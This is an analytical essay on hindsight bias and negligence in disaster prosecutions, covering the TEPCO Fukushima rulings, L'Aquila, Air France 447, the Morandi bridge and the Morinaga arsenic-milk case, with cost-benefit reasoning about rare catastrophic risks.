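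The court accepted that a seawall would have taken too long. It thought that the directors should have ordered a stopgap while the experts continued their study, and that staff would have responded by making the buildings and the rooms with vital equipment watertight. Engineers would probably have designed all of this protection for about 5 m of water, the greatest depth in the 2008 calculation. With normal safety factors, the watertight doors would have withstood water 7 to 10 m deep. The tsunami was actually 1.5 to 5.5 m deep around the main buildings.

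The High Court's criminal judges thought the doors would have been designed for only about 1 m of water in the main parts of the turbine buildings. Whether the doors would have held depends largely on whether they were designed for the conditions at each location or for those at the worst place on the site. This is a disagreement about engineering practice, but knowing how deep the real flood was could make the stronger design seem the natural choice.

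The District Court used later knowledge inconsistently when deciding which precautions TEPCO's staff would have thought of. It rejected the shareholders' claim that TEPCO should have kept batteries, power trucks and pumps on high ground, because people might have thought of this only after the accident. But it found that staff would have thought of watertight doors, relying partly on TEPCO's work at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after the accident, where the idea had occurred to staff naturally. They had just seen seawater disable another TEPCO plant, so the later work is weak evidence of what staff would have thought of in 2008.

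The court had better evidence from before the accident. TEPCO had made some doors watertight after the 1991 leak, and a handout for its executives in February 2008 mentioned sealing doors and strengthening buildings. By September 2009 another company, Japan Atomic Power, had fitted doors and barriers against flooding at its Tokai No. 2 plant. The High Court judges noted in 2025 that Japan Atomic Power had not worked out what conditions the doors had to withstand, and they considered the work inadequate. The work at Tokai is therefore good evidence that engineers could think of watertight doors, but weaker evidence that they would have built strong ones.

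The 13.321 trillion yen consisted of 1.615 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water, 7.083 trillion for compensation to victims, and 4.623 trillion for decontamination and waste storage. The fifth director had also breached his duty, but he owed nothing because his breach began only in about July 2010, when there was no longer a high probability that new work could prevent the accident.

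### Why the High Court reversed it

The Tokyo High Court agreed with the District Court that the directors did not have to foresee a tsunami as large as the real one, only one that rose above the 10 m ground. But it thought the District Court had chosen the wrong precaution.

It argues that evidence strong enough to oblige the directors to order urgent defences must have meant that such a tsunami could come at any time. Running the reactors during the work would then have meant accepting a catastrophe if the tsunami came before it was finished. The directors would therefore have had to order a shutdown, so they needed evidence strong enough to justify one, even to the people who cared most about the cost. TEPCO would have had to stop its neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant too, and together the two plants produced about 23% of the electricity its customers needed. Fuel for replacement power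 cost more than ten times as much per kilowatt-hour as nuclear fuel.

The judges found that the Long-Term Assessment did not meet this requirement. They gave several of the same reasons as the criminal courts, but also examined how the experts had reached their conclusion. When the experts could not agree where the earthquake of 1611 had started, an official said it would be better to place it off the Sanriku coast "as a warning". Before publication, the Cabinet Office objected that the assessment was too uncertain to justify large investments, and had a note of caution added to the preface. The judges thought the experts had discussed the science sincerely but had settled some doubtful points with disaster prevention in mind.

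The judges also stressed that nobody had felt any urgency, including the TEPCO engineers who wanted defences, the outside experts and the regulator. This is useful evidence of how the risk looked before the accident, although much of it comes from later testimony, some of it by people with reason to play down what they had feared. But a lack of urgency is a poor test for a rare hazard. An earthquake that happens on average every 530 years is no more urgent in one year than in another. The judges themselves wrote that the estimated chance of such an earthquake off Fukushima within 30 years was not low.

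The main weakness in the court's reasoning is the step from urgent defences to a shutdown. At one earthquake every 530 years, the chance of one during two years of work on doors would have been about 0.4%, and not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant. People would disagree about whether to accept that risk for two years. But the court ruled out running the plant while the work was done, and so treated the danger of continued operation as a reason to demand stronger evidence before the directors had to do anything.

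The court also doubted the stopgap for a separate reason: it held that operators at the time would not have relied on doors alone against water 3 to 5 m deep and would have planned walls or breakwaters first. Like the Supreme Court's reasoning in 2022, this argument concerns what TEPCO would have built. It does not show that the directors were entitled to order nothing while they waited.

The High Court repeatedly limited itself to the scientific knowledge and social norms of the time before the accident, although, unlike the criminal judges, it did not warn against hindsight by name. At the end of its reasons, it added that courts should now move towards accepting less specific foreseeability and holding the directors of nuclear operators to a stricter duty. The judges thus applied the lessons of the accident only to future cases. This is a sensible way to keep hindsight out of a judgment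 if the earlier norms were as lenient as the court believed.

### What the disagreement can show

The comparison cannot measure hindsight bias, because everyone who judged the TEPCO documents in court knew about the accident. If all the decision-makers had found the executives at fault, that could have reflected hindsight or strong evidence. The acquittals could reflect careful judgment, overcorrection for hindsight or a high standard of proof.

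The different outcomes also do not show that some judges resisted hindsight bias better than others. The citizens' panel, the District Court and Miura reached the conclusions that hindsight would favour, but each gave reasons that a person could have given in 2010. The panel's decision is also weak evidence on whether laypeople are more biased than judges, because it is a single result from a body that did not hear a full trial.

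The two rulings in the shareholders' suit are the most informative pair to compare, because the parties, the legal claim and most of the evidence were the same. They reached opposite results mainly because the District Court considered a stopgap measure and the High Court considered a shutdown. The courts also disagreed about the science, since the District Court trusted an official consensus that the High Court thought was shaped partly by a wish to warn people. These differences are enough to explain the reversal, whether or not hindsight also played a part.

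Written records from before the accident are a better substitute for a foresight group. Soon after Muto decided in July 2008 to ask for more research, TEPCO's engineers wrote in a paper for other power companies that they could not rule out the Long-Term Assessment, and that TEPCO should put whatever defences it could in place without waiting for the research. According to evidence in the High Court judgment, someone at Japan Atomic Power asked whether it was acceptable to put the problem off, though the company eventually agreed to TEPCO's plan. None of the companies or scholars TEPCO consulted suggested stopping the plant in the meantime. People who did not know what was coming could therefore see a case for partial precautions, which supports the District Court's view of the directors' duty. But their silence about a shutdown supports the courts that refused to require one.

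## Prosecutions after disasters in Italy and France

The courts that judged TEPCO's executives disagreed mainly about which precaution to consider. Three European prosecutions allow a different comparison. In each, judges convicted some defendants and cleared others over the same deaths, or the verdicts changed on appeal, so the scale of the disaster cannot explain the different outcomes.

### L'Aquila: a reassurance before an earthquake

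For several months before April 2009, a swarm of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy that a large earthquake had wrecked in 1703. A laboratory technician alarmed residents by predicting a strong earthquake from measurements of radon gas. On 31 March, the day after a magnitude 4.1 tremor, Italy's Civil Protection Department brought experts to the city for a short meeting. Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

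Prosecutors charged six scientists and the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, with manslaughter, accusing them of assessing the danger carelessly and reassuring the public. Much of the foreign press reported instead that Italy was trying seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake. Some families in L'Aquila traditionally left the house after a strong tremor. Relatives testified that several victims had stayed indoors despite two tremors on the night of the earthquake, because officials had told them not to worry.

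In October 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years, two more than the prosecutors had requested. Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but he held the defendants responsible for 29 of the deaths because he thought those victims would otherwise have gone outside.

The scientists knew about the swarm, the city's history and its fragile old buildings, but also that most swarms end harmlessly. A swarm can make a strong earthquake a hundred times more likely and still leave the chance below 1% on any given day. At the meeting they called a strong earthquake unlikely but said they could not rule it out. In November 2014 the L'Aquila Court of Appeal found these statements sound by the seismology of March 2009 and acquitted all six scientists.

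De Bernardinis, by contrast, said in a television interview recorded before the meeting that scientists saw no danger because the swarm was steadily discharging energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested relaxing with a glass of wine. The claim about energy was wrong by the science of the time. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases roughly 2,000 times as much energy as one of 4.1, so a few hundred small tremors release only a small fraction of the energy of a large one. The appeal court upheld his conviction only for the victims whose decision to stay indoors it could link to his words, and it cut his sentence to two years, suspended. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, confirmed both the acquittals and the partial conviction in November 2015.

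The appeal court's distinction is a good example of ex ante judgment. De Bernardinis could have avoided giving a false explanation of the swarm without foreseeing the earthquake, and an accurate statement would have had no drawback. Evidence of causation was more vulnerable to hindsight. Fischhoff and Beyth found that people misremember their own predictions after learning an outcome, and the relatives had to recall why somebody else had stayed in bed. After the earthquake, a televised reassurance would come to mind more easily than tiredness or the cold.

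### Air France 447: two verdicts on the same negligence

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked all three of its pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the problem and put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

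The probes had failed before. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes at cruising altitude. Nine of these happened in 2008, and Airbus could not explain the increase. Air France's own crews reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009. Crews mentioned a stall warning in seven of these reports, and two captains wrote that the failure could destabilise a crew.

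Air France repeatedly asked Airbus for a solution. In April 2009 Airbus passed on test results suggesting that a newer probe worked better in ice crystals, and the airline decided to replace the probes on its whole long-haul fleet. The first batch arrived six days before the crash, but the aircraft involved still had the old type.

There were also reasons to think the danger was modest. Every earlier crew had kept control. Air France's safety staff interviewed most of the pilots who had reported incidents and concluded that there was no immediate threat. Airbus classed the failure as "major", a category below "hazardous", because it assumed that airlines trained their crews to deal with it. The European regulator reviewed the incidents with Airbus and agreed in March 2009 that it did not need to make new probes compulsory.

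Sixteen failures without a crash are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If one such failure in 50 ended in a crash, there would still be a 72% chance of seeing none in 16 failures, but at nine failures a year, that rate would produce a crash every five or six years. Airbus could have done this calculation in 2008. It had also identified how a crash might happen. That December, it told a training conference that frozen probes, among other problems, could lead to a stall.

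A Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023, although it found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), Airbus's failures included not replacing the probes and not combining the airlines' reports to see the wider pattern. Air France had failed to remind its pilots of the earlier incidents. But the judge said that a "probable causal link" between the negligence and the crash was not enough for a conviction. The prosecutors had told the court that they could not establish guilt.

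On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum, as the Paris Court of Appeal's *Arrêt rendu par la cour d’appel de Paris le 21 mai 2026* (2026) records. This time the prosecutors had asked for a conviction. The court's summary of the faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), criticises Airbus for four things:

- It did not give pilots a message on the cockpit display explaining the cause of the failure.
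- It did not introduce a procedure for recovering from a stall.
- It underestimated how serious the failure was.
- It was slow to inform airlines.

Air France had trained its crews inadequately and made too little use of the crews' reports from 2008 and 2009. The judges held that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way.

Most of these criticisms refer to information that the companies had before the crash. The court said, for example, that Airbus should have changed the display as soon as incidents involving all three probes began. Its reasoning about the stall procedure is more open to hindsight bias. According to the summary, flight 447 reached an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) of 41.5 degrees, and the procedure would have helped the crew respond. In Air France's earlier incidents, this angle had never exceeded 13 degrees. Like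 the height of the tsunami at Fukushima, the angle reached in the crash is evidence about causation, not about whether Airbus should have thought of the procedure earlier. The warning at the training conference is better evidence on that question.

Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court also called the accident a "foretold catastrophe". The phrase is not in the court's summary, and the evidence does not fully support it. The earlier incidents made another sensor failure almost certain, but it was much harder to predict whether a crew would lose control.

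The judges also did not accept that the regulator's inaction excused Airbus. They thought Airbus had kept the regulator from ordering changes or grounding the aircraft by rating the failure as less serious than it was. The Tokyo High Court had dismissed a similar argument about TEPCO and its regulator as reasoning backwards from the result. The French judges' view is more convincing in principle, but the European regulator had heard about 17 incidents by December 2008, so it had some opportunity to disagree with Airbus.

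The two French verdicts differ mainly on causation, and hindsight cannot explain why only one court found it, since both knew about the crash. Nobody can rerun the flight with better-trained pilots. Earlier crews had coped with similar failures, which suggests that this crew's reaction mattered a great deal. It seems fairer to say that better training would probably have saved the aircraft than that it certainly would have. But French law also covers those who help to create the situation that made the harm possible. A court can be sure that poor training contributed to the pilots' confusion even if it is unsure whether good training would have prevented the crash.

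It also mattered that the defendants were companies. Under Article 121-3 of the French Penal Code, an individual who contributes indirectly to a death is guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of. For a company, ordinary negligence is enough. An Air France manager who had honestly relied on the pilots' interviews would therefore have had a better defence than the airline did.

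Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the conviction contradicts the investigating judges' 2019 decision to drop the case, the prosecutors' earlier position, and the acquittal. Airbus and Air France said they would appeal to France's highest court, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). That court reviews how judges applied the law and does not reconsider the facts, though it could order another trial.

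### The Morandi bridge: decay inside the concrete

The Morandi bridge carried a motorway across Genoa. Its deck hung from stays of steel cable encased in concrete. The concrete protected the steel from the weather but hid any corrosion from inspectors. On 14 August 2018 the stays on pier 9, one of the bridge's three tall supports, gave way, and part of the bridge collapsed, killing 43 people.

The operator, Autostrade per l'Italia, had several warnings about this part of the bridge. In the early 1990s engineers found severe corrosion in the stays of pier 11 and reinforced them with new external cables, but did not reinforce the stays of pier 9 in the same way. In 2017 researchers from the Polytechnic University of Milan, whom Autostrade had hired, found that the stays of pier 9 were behaving abnormally and recommended further investigation. Autostrade was already planning to strengthen the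 stays of piers 9 and 10, and the work was due to begin after the summer of 2018.

The planned work could support either side, since it suggests that managers knew about a weakness but thought they had time to fix it. At the trial, Gianni Mion, a former executive of the Benetton family's holding company, which controlled Autostrade, described a meeting in 2010 at which he heard that the bridge had a design defect and might collapse. That warning would be far more alarming than anything in the Milan study. But Mion testified in 2023, almost five years after the collapse and 13 years after the meeting, so hindsight could have made him remember the warning as clearer than it was. The reports and plans from before 2018 are more reliable evidence.

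The defence argued that the bridge collapsed because of a hidden flaw from its construction that nobody could have known about. The strength of that argument depends on whether a reasonable inspection would have found the flaw. The corrosion at pier 11 was a good reason to open up the concrete at pier 9 and look at the cables, since drilling a few inspection holes requires much weaker evidence of danger than closing a motorway.

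On 16 July 2026 a court in Genoa sentenced Autostrade's former chief executive, Giovanni Castellucci, to 12 years in prison over the Morandi bridge collapse. Prosecutors said that several of the 57 defendants had known of structural risks and failed to act on them, according to Xinhua's *Former Italian highway company CEO sentenced to 12 years over Morandi bridge* (2026). Autostrade and its maintenance subsidiary, SPEA, had left the case earlier by agreeing to pay about €30 million. The court convicted 32 people, according to Euronews' *Ex-CEO among 32 convicted over deadly Genoa bridge collapse* (2026).

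The judges did not simply accept the prosecutors' view of who was most to blame. Giornale di Brescia's *Ponte Morandi, l’ex ad di Autostrade Castellucci condannato a 12 anni* gives the sentences that prosecutors sought and the court imposed for four executives:

| Executive | Position | Sought | Imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giovanni Castellucci | Chief executive, Autostrade | 18.5 years | 12 years |
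| Michele Donferri Mitelli | Third in seniority, Autostrade | 15.5 years | 11 years |
| Paolo Berti | Second in seniority, Autostrade | 12.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Antonino Galatà | Chief executive, SPEA | 7 years | 5.5 years |

Berti received half the sentence of a more junior colleague, so rank alone did not determine the punishment. The court may have thought that Berti knew less or had less responsibility for the stays, but the length of the sentences is not enough to confirm this. Italian judges announce a verdict first and explain it later in writing, and the sentences alone do not show how the judges treated knowledge gained after the collapse. The verdict can also change on appeal, as it did for the scientists in L'Aquila, who were sentenced to six years and then acquitted.

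### Did the warnings or the death toll predict the verdicts?

A warning can be specific about what might fail, repeated, or quantified. The European cases differ on all three.

| Accused | Deaths in the disaster | Specific? | Repeated? | Quantified? | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila scientists | 309 | No, a swarm gives no date or size | Yes, many tremors | Only as a low probability | Acquitted |
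| De Bernardinis | 309 | No | Yes | Only as a low probability | Convicted in part, for a false reassurance |
| Airbus and Air France | 228 | Yes, the same sensor failure | Yes, at least 16 incidents | Incidents counted, chance of a crash not estimated | Convicted |
| Morandi executives | 43 | Yes, the stays | Yes, from the 1990s to 2017 | Partly, through measurements of the stays | 32 of 57 defendants convicted |

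The death toll is a poor predictor of these results. The deadliest disaster led to six acquittals and a suspended sentence, while the longest prison terms followed the least deadly. However, the sentences are hard to compare because the offences differed and a company cannot be imprisoned. Castellucci's convictions included vehicular homicide, according to South China Morning Post's *Ex-Italian highway chief jailed for 12 years over Genoa bridge disaster* (2026). Italian law punishes that offence more heavily than ordinary manslaughter.

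The verdicts fit how specific the warnings were better than how often they were repeated or whether anyone had quantified the risk. Courts convicted where someone had identified the part that later failed, and acquitted the L'Aquila scientists, who had only a general sign of danger. That sign was repeated too, since tremors had shaken L'Aquila for months. None of the accused, whether convicted or acquitted, seems to have had an accepted estimate of the chance of disaster.

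Even the specificity of the warnings leaves much unexplained. The two French verdicts differed although they dealt with the same warnings, and De Bernardinis's offence was what he told the public. The Japanese acquittals fit only in part. JR West's presidents had no specific warning about the curve, but two of the TEPCO executives knew of a calculation that gave a tsunami height for their own plant. The burden of taking precautions may explain some of this difference. The Italian and French cases involved inspecting cables, training pilots or speaking accurately, whereas the Tokyo criminal courts considered whether the executives should have shut down a nuclear plant.

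With so few cases, many other explanations would fit equally well. Hindsight bias could also affect the classification in the table. The Milan study looks like a specific warning of the collapse partly because pier 9 later fell. Someone reading it in 2017 might have seen a routine request for more tests.

### The cases that never reach a court

Studying more judgments would not solve this problem, because courts see only a small and unusual share of risky decisions. Airlines flew with the same type of probe and much the same training during the earlier incidents, but no one was tried for manslaughter because no one had died. If the companies' preparation was negligent on 1 June 2009, it was probably just as negligent a month before, yet the court records leave out the flights that took the same risk and landed safely.

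This selection can make warnings look much more informative than they were. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 old bridges have a written warning on file, and that bridges with and without warnings are equally likely to collapse. If ten bridges collapse, about six will have a warning on file. If prosecutors bring charges only in those six cases and win them all, every conviction will follow a documented warning. Anyone who studied only the judgments would conclude that the warnings had predicted the collapses, because they would not see the other 594 bridges that had warnings and were still standing.

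Real warnings are usually better evidence than this, but court judgments alone do not show how much better. Prosecutors also tend to choose cases with striking documents, which makes it hard to tell whether the documents led to the convictions or only to the charges. This selection affects the comparison with death tolls, because all three disasters killed dozens or hundreds of people. These cases do not show whether prosecutors would have brought charges over a similar failure that killed one person.

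As in the TEPCO litigation, every judge in these cases knew the outcome. Conviction rates alone cannot show how much this biased the judgments, because they also depend on the strength of the cases brought. A 90% rate could result from severe bias or from prosecutors bringing only strong cases, and a 10% rate could occur with just as much bias if most of the charges were weak. To measure the bias, researchers would need people to judge the same files without knowing the outcome. They would also need judgments of files from bridges that did not fall and flights that landed safely.

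## Whether judging from before the event protects people who accept rare catastrophic risks

Ex ante judgment limits a court to the evidence available before the disaster. Even without hindsight bias, the court would still need a separate rule, a probability threshold, to decide how unlikely a disaster must be before someone may ignore it. Courts usually apply the two rules together, so it is easy to blame one for the effects of the other.

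Suppose engineers tell the head of a chemical company that a tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a gas that would kill 5,000 people, and that a valve costing one million yen would prevent it. He refuses to buy the valve, and the gas escapes. A court that judges ex ante uses the 1 in 10,000 estimate, which means an average of half a death a year, and can easily convict him. If the court also holds that nobody has to act on a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000, it must acquit him. He is therefore protected by the threshold, whereas ex ante judgment mainly protects other people, such as a manager who had no way of knowing about the tank.

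The two rules do interact. In a court with that threshold, judges affected by hindsight might estimate the 1 in 10,000 risk as 1 in 500 and convict. Without that bias they would acquit, but only because of the threshold. Sanchirico suggested using the accident as evidence of what the defendant believed beforehand. If the court refuses to do so, ex ante judgment can also protect a knowing risk-taker directly.

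### The Morinaga milk case

An older Japanese case shows that a court can judge from before the event and still punish people for ignoring a small risk. In the summer of 1955, powdered milk containing arsenic poisoned 12,131 babies in western Japan and killed 130 of them, according to a government survey cited by Shoji and Sugai. The milk came from Morinaga's plant in Tokushima, which added a little sodium phosphate to help the powder dissolve. The plant ordered this chemical from a local dealer by name, without asking for the purer grades used in medicines and laboratories. Nine deliveries were fine, but three later ones contained reprocessed waste from alumina production, sold under the same name. The Takamatsu High Court (1966) put the arsenic content of this waste at 4.2% to 6.3%, at least 140 times the level the court considered harmless.

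The judges assessed the danger by what people in the trade could have known in 1955. They rejected the prosecutors' claim that genuine sodium phosphate might contain dangerous amounts of arsenic, because no manufacturer had sold any that did. But they accepted that a box might occasionally be mislabeled. Some wholesalers, for example, had manufacturers deliver the chemical in unmarked containers and added the labels themselves, so that customers could not buy directly from the manufacturer.

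The chance of such a mix-up was small, but the judges asked whether that alone could justify ignoring it, since the plant could very easily have avoided the danger by ordering a purer grade or running a simple chemical test (Shi 2025, *危惧感説の再検討*). The prices in the judgment support their reasoning. According to the charges, about 210 kg of the waste product went into roughly 850,000 cans of milk, and the dealer had paid less than 20,000 yen for it. A chemical ten times as expensive would have added about a fifth of a yen to the cost of each can.

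The High Court overturned the defendants' acquittal, and the Supreme Court dismissed their appeal. At the retrial in 1973, the Tokushima District Court sentenced the plant's production manager to three years in prison. The TEPCO executives' acquittals therefore cannot have followed only from judging the risk as it appeared before the accident. They also depended on the requirement of a "realistic possibility" and on the court's view that only a shutdown could have prevented the accident.

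### How the threshold should change with the harm

The cost-benefit test of negligence, which Kamin and Rachlinski gave their mock jurors, requires a precaution when its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the harm, L. The precaution is therefore required when P is greater than B/L, a threshold that rises with the cost of the precaution and falls as the harm grows. If a precaution costs one million yen a year, a company must take it when the yearly chance of harm is above 1 in 1,000 if the harm would be one billion yen, and above 1 in 10 million if the harm would be ten trillion yen.

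A fixed probability threshold, by contrast, allows more expected harm the worse the possible disaster is. If nobody has to act on a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000, a company may impose an expected loss of almost one million yen a year when a disaster would cause one billion yen of harm, and almost ten billion yen a year when it would cause ten trillion.

The TEPCO judgments fall somewhere between these two approaches. The Tokyo High Court did not define "realistic possibility" as a number, and it considered how well founded the warning was as well as how probable the tsunami was. It required more foreseeability because a shutdown would have been such a heavy burden, which corresponds to B in the formula.

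The size of the harm had less influence. The District Court, whose reasoning the High Court upheld, acknowledged that a nuclear accident could be devastating. But it thought that putting too much weight on this would oblige operators to prepare for every possible tsunami, which would make it impossible to run a nuclear plant even though the law allows it. The cost-benefit test would not have this result, because it does not require precautions that cost too much for the risk they remove.

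Shi points out that the judges at the Morinaga retrial had taken the size of the harm more seriously. They said that precautions must be greater when a danger could lead to a large explosion, a train disaster or mass poisoning. The derailment and the nuclear accident were disasters of this kind, but the courts in those cases limited the duty to what the degree of foreseeability justified.

### What TEPCO's losses would have justified

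The Tokyo District Court awarded 13.3 trillion yen in the shareholders' suit, and this amount can serve as a rough value for L, the loss from an accident. Multiplying it by the yearly chance of an accident gives the most a company should spend each year on a precaution that removes the whole risk.

| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected loss per year | Expected loss over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
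| 1 in 100,000 | 133 million yen | 2.7 billion yen |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 billion yen | 27 billion yen |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6.7 billion yen | 133 billion yen |

The top two rows are close to TEPCO's estimates for a tsunami above 10 m. The bottom row is roughly what follows if the Long-Term Assessment had a 50% chance of being right and half of the earthquakes it described would have flooded the plant.

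TEPCO's engineers expected an offshore breakwater to cost tens of billions of yen. If it cost 30 billion and lasted 20 years, that would be 1.5 billion a year, ignoring interest. If the yearly chance of an accident were 1 in 100,000, this would be about 11 times the expected yearly loss. The breakwater would be worth its cost only if the chance were above about 1 in 8,900, so building it would be narrowly unjustified at 1 in 10,000 and easily justified at 1 in 2,000. This assumes that the breakwater would have prevented every such accident. If it had prevented only a quarter of them, the chance would have to be above about 1 in 2,200.

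The case for cheaper measures is much stronger. Watertight doors that prevented half of the accidents over 20 years would be worth up to 1.3 billion yen at a probability of 1 in 100,000, and up to 13 billion yen at 1 in 10,000. Sending the 2008 calculation to the regulator would have cost almost nothing, so it passes a cost-benefit test at any of these probabilities.

A shutdown would not have been justified at any of these probabilities. The plant's six reactors had a capacity of about 4.7 gigawatts, so at 70% of capacity they would have produced about 29 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Even at a probability of 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is less than a quarter of a yen per kilowatt-hour. Replacement fuel cost more than ten times as much as nuclear fuel, so a shutdown would almost certainly have added several yen per kilowatt-hour. On these figures, the courts were right not to require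 a shutdown, but that does not excuse a failure to take any other precautions.

The calculation leaves out a lot. The award covered only TEPCO's losses, not the suffering of people who lost their homes or the possibility of a much worse accident. The shareholders had claimed 22 trillion yen, as Maeda notes, and at that figure the breakwater would pass at a risk of 1 in 10,000. A company or a country may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin. But precautions could cause harm too. The Tokyo High Court heard that some people at TEPCO opposed a breakwater because it could direct a tsunami's force towards neighbouring areas. A long shutdown could cause power shortages.

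The result also depends on which harms a criminal court may count. Professional negligence resulting in death or injury is an offence against people, not property. If each of the 44 deaths in the indictment is valued at an invented figure of one billion yen, the total is 44 billion yen. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of the accident each year, the expected loss is only 4.4 million yen a year. If a court counted nothing else, even fairly cheap precautions could fail the test. But before the accident, nobody could have been confident that so few people would die.

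None of this settles whether the executives were negligent, because the result for the breakwater depends mainly on the disputed probability. Raising the loss from 13 to 22 trillion yen less than doubles the expected loss, whereas switching from TEPCO's lowest probability estimate to the one based on the Long-Term Assessment changes it by a factor of 50.

### Other ways the law protects risk-takers

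Industry custom can protect defendants even if they fail the cost-benefit test. The Tokyo High Court treated the precautions of other nuclear operators as an important guide to the level of safety TEPCO had to provide. Japanese courts do not always accept this defence. In the Morinaga case, the judges held that following the regulations was not enough to satisfy the duty of care.

The trials over HIV-contaminated blood products had mixed results. Shi writes that the Tokyo District Court accepted in 2001 that a doctor at Teikyo University had not breached the standards of the time by continuing to use the products. The health ministry official whose conviction the Supreme Court upheld in 2008 had a weaker defence. Safer, heat-treated products were widely available by January 1986, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Case 2005 (A) 947*.

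Frequent accidents expose bad habits, so custom is a reasonable guide to common dangers. It is a poor guide to rare ones, because a whole industry could share a dangerous practice for decades without finding out. If 20 plants each have a yearly accident risk of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 92% chance that none of them will have an accident in 40 years.

Scientific uncertainty also helps the accused. In the example of the factory near a disputed natural hazard, the evidence justified only 10% confidence that the yearly chance was 1 in 1,000, so a prosecutor could not prove that figure beyond reasonable doubt. But the average yearly chance, weighted by confidence in each estimate, was still about 1 in 9,200. If a disaster caused losses as large as TEPCO's, the expected loss would be about 1.4 billion yen a year.

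A court could respect the burden of proof and still take this into account if it instead asked the prosecution to prove that the owner had evidence justifying 10% confidence in the higher figure. Reports and emails might prove this even if experts never agree about the hazard. The presumption of innocence gives defendants the benefit of doubts about what they knew and did, but it does not mean they were entitled to treat an uncertain danger as no danger.

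A company can protect its executives further by not looking for such evidence. The prosecution of the TEPCO executives relied heavily on a calculation that TEPCO had commissioned, and the case would have been much weaker if the company had never asked for one. The District Court also thought that the executives of such a large company could generally rely on what the responsible departments reported to them. This view is realistic about how large companies work, but it gives executives a reason to prefer departments that report little.

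Shi describes a possible solution from two legal scholars, Matsumiya and Yamamoto. When circumstances should make a person uneasy, that person has a duty to gather information. Someone who fails to do so is negligent only if the information would have made the danger specific enough to require action. Yamamoto compares this to a driver who isn't watching the road and doesn't know that the light is red, but knows enough about driving to have a duty to look. This rule makes ignorance a much weaker defence, but it requires proof of what an investigation would have found, which would have been hard to establish in the JR West case.

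Finally, some harm is too large for anyone to pay for. A director with one billion yen could pay less than 1/13,000 of the Tokyo District Court's award. The threat of prison is supposed to deter people when damages can't, but the maximum sentence for professional negligence is five years however many people die. Even if every accident led to that sentence, an executive who accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of an accident would face an expected sentence of about four hours for each year in charge. At 1 in 100,000, it would be about 26 minutes. Conscience, reputation and fear of a long trial may matter more to most executives, but a prison sentence that depends on a rare disaster gives them little additional reason to be careful.

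### Reasons to keep some protection

If courts did not guard against hindsight bias, people might take too many precautions. In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou model the bias as a judge underestimating how much work an auditor did to prevent an investor's loss.

As a numerical example of the model, suppose the expected loss is 100 without any auditing, and x units of work reduce it to 100/(1 + x). The total of work and expected loss is lowest at x = 9, when it is 9 + 10 = 19, so an unbiased court requires nine units. If the judge overlooks four units, the auditor has to do 13 to seem careful. This costs less than doing nine and paying for the losses, so the auditor does 13, and the total rises to about 20.1.

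When the judge's bias is very strong, the auditor goes back to the efficient amount of work, which is nine units. If the judge overlooks 12 units, the auditor would need to do 21 to escape liability. It is cheaper to do nine and pay compensation when losses occur, at a total cost of 19. Training that reduced the judge's bias from 12 units to eight would then backfire, because the auditor would do 17 units to avoid liability. Bigus and Georgiou therefore warn that partial debiasing can cause excessive care.

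The warning that partial debiasing can backfire probably matters little for real courts. Under the model's formula, this can happen only if the judge initially overlooks more work than a careful auditor would do. In the example, the careful auditor does nine units of work, so the judge would have to overlook at least ten. The result for mild bias is more plausible and supports guarding against hindsight.

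The model also assumes that the auditor can pay for the whole loss. When Bigus and Georgiou cap the auditor's liability at less than a quarter of the loss, the auditor takes too little care whether or not the judge is biased. With the numbers above and a cap of 1%, the auditor would do no work. Someone who could cause a trillion-yen disaster is in much the same position, except that their limited wealth sets the cap. For such a person, too little care may be a greater danger than too much.

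Prosecuting people only when an accident happens can also be unfair to the unlucky. The Japan Times (2020) reported the case of an assistant nurse at a care home who gave a doughnut to an 85-year-old woman, who died after eating it. A court fined the nurse 200,000 yen for not checking that the home had changed the woman's snack to jelly, but the Tokyo High Court later acquitted her. Other carers have surely made similar mistakes without hurting anyone, and they did not face a criminal trial.

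Fear of prosecution may also discourage people from reporting mistakes. JR West's drivers may have kept quiet about speeding on curves because the company punished them for errors, and a threat of prison could have a stronger effect. This argument supports protecting people who report a danger, especially junior staff, much more strongly than it supports protecting an executive who receives the report and does nothing.

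These arguments support judging risks from before the event and restraint in using the criminal law, but not a fixed probability threshold. A court can avoid exaggerating a 1 in 10,000 risk and still ask whether a cheap precaution would have been worthwhile.

### Whether a vague sense of danger is enough

The legal scholar Hideo Fujiki used the Morinaga judgment to develop a theory of negligence that would cover more of these risks. Under this sense-of-danger theory (*kigukan-setsu*), a defendant can be found negligent if an ordinary person would have felt uneasy about the possibility of that kind of harm, even if the defendant could not have foreseen how it would happen.

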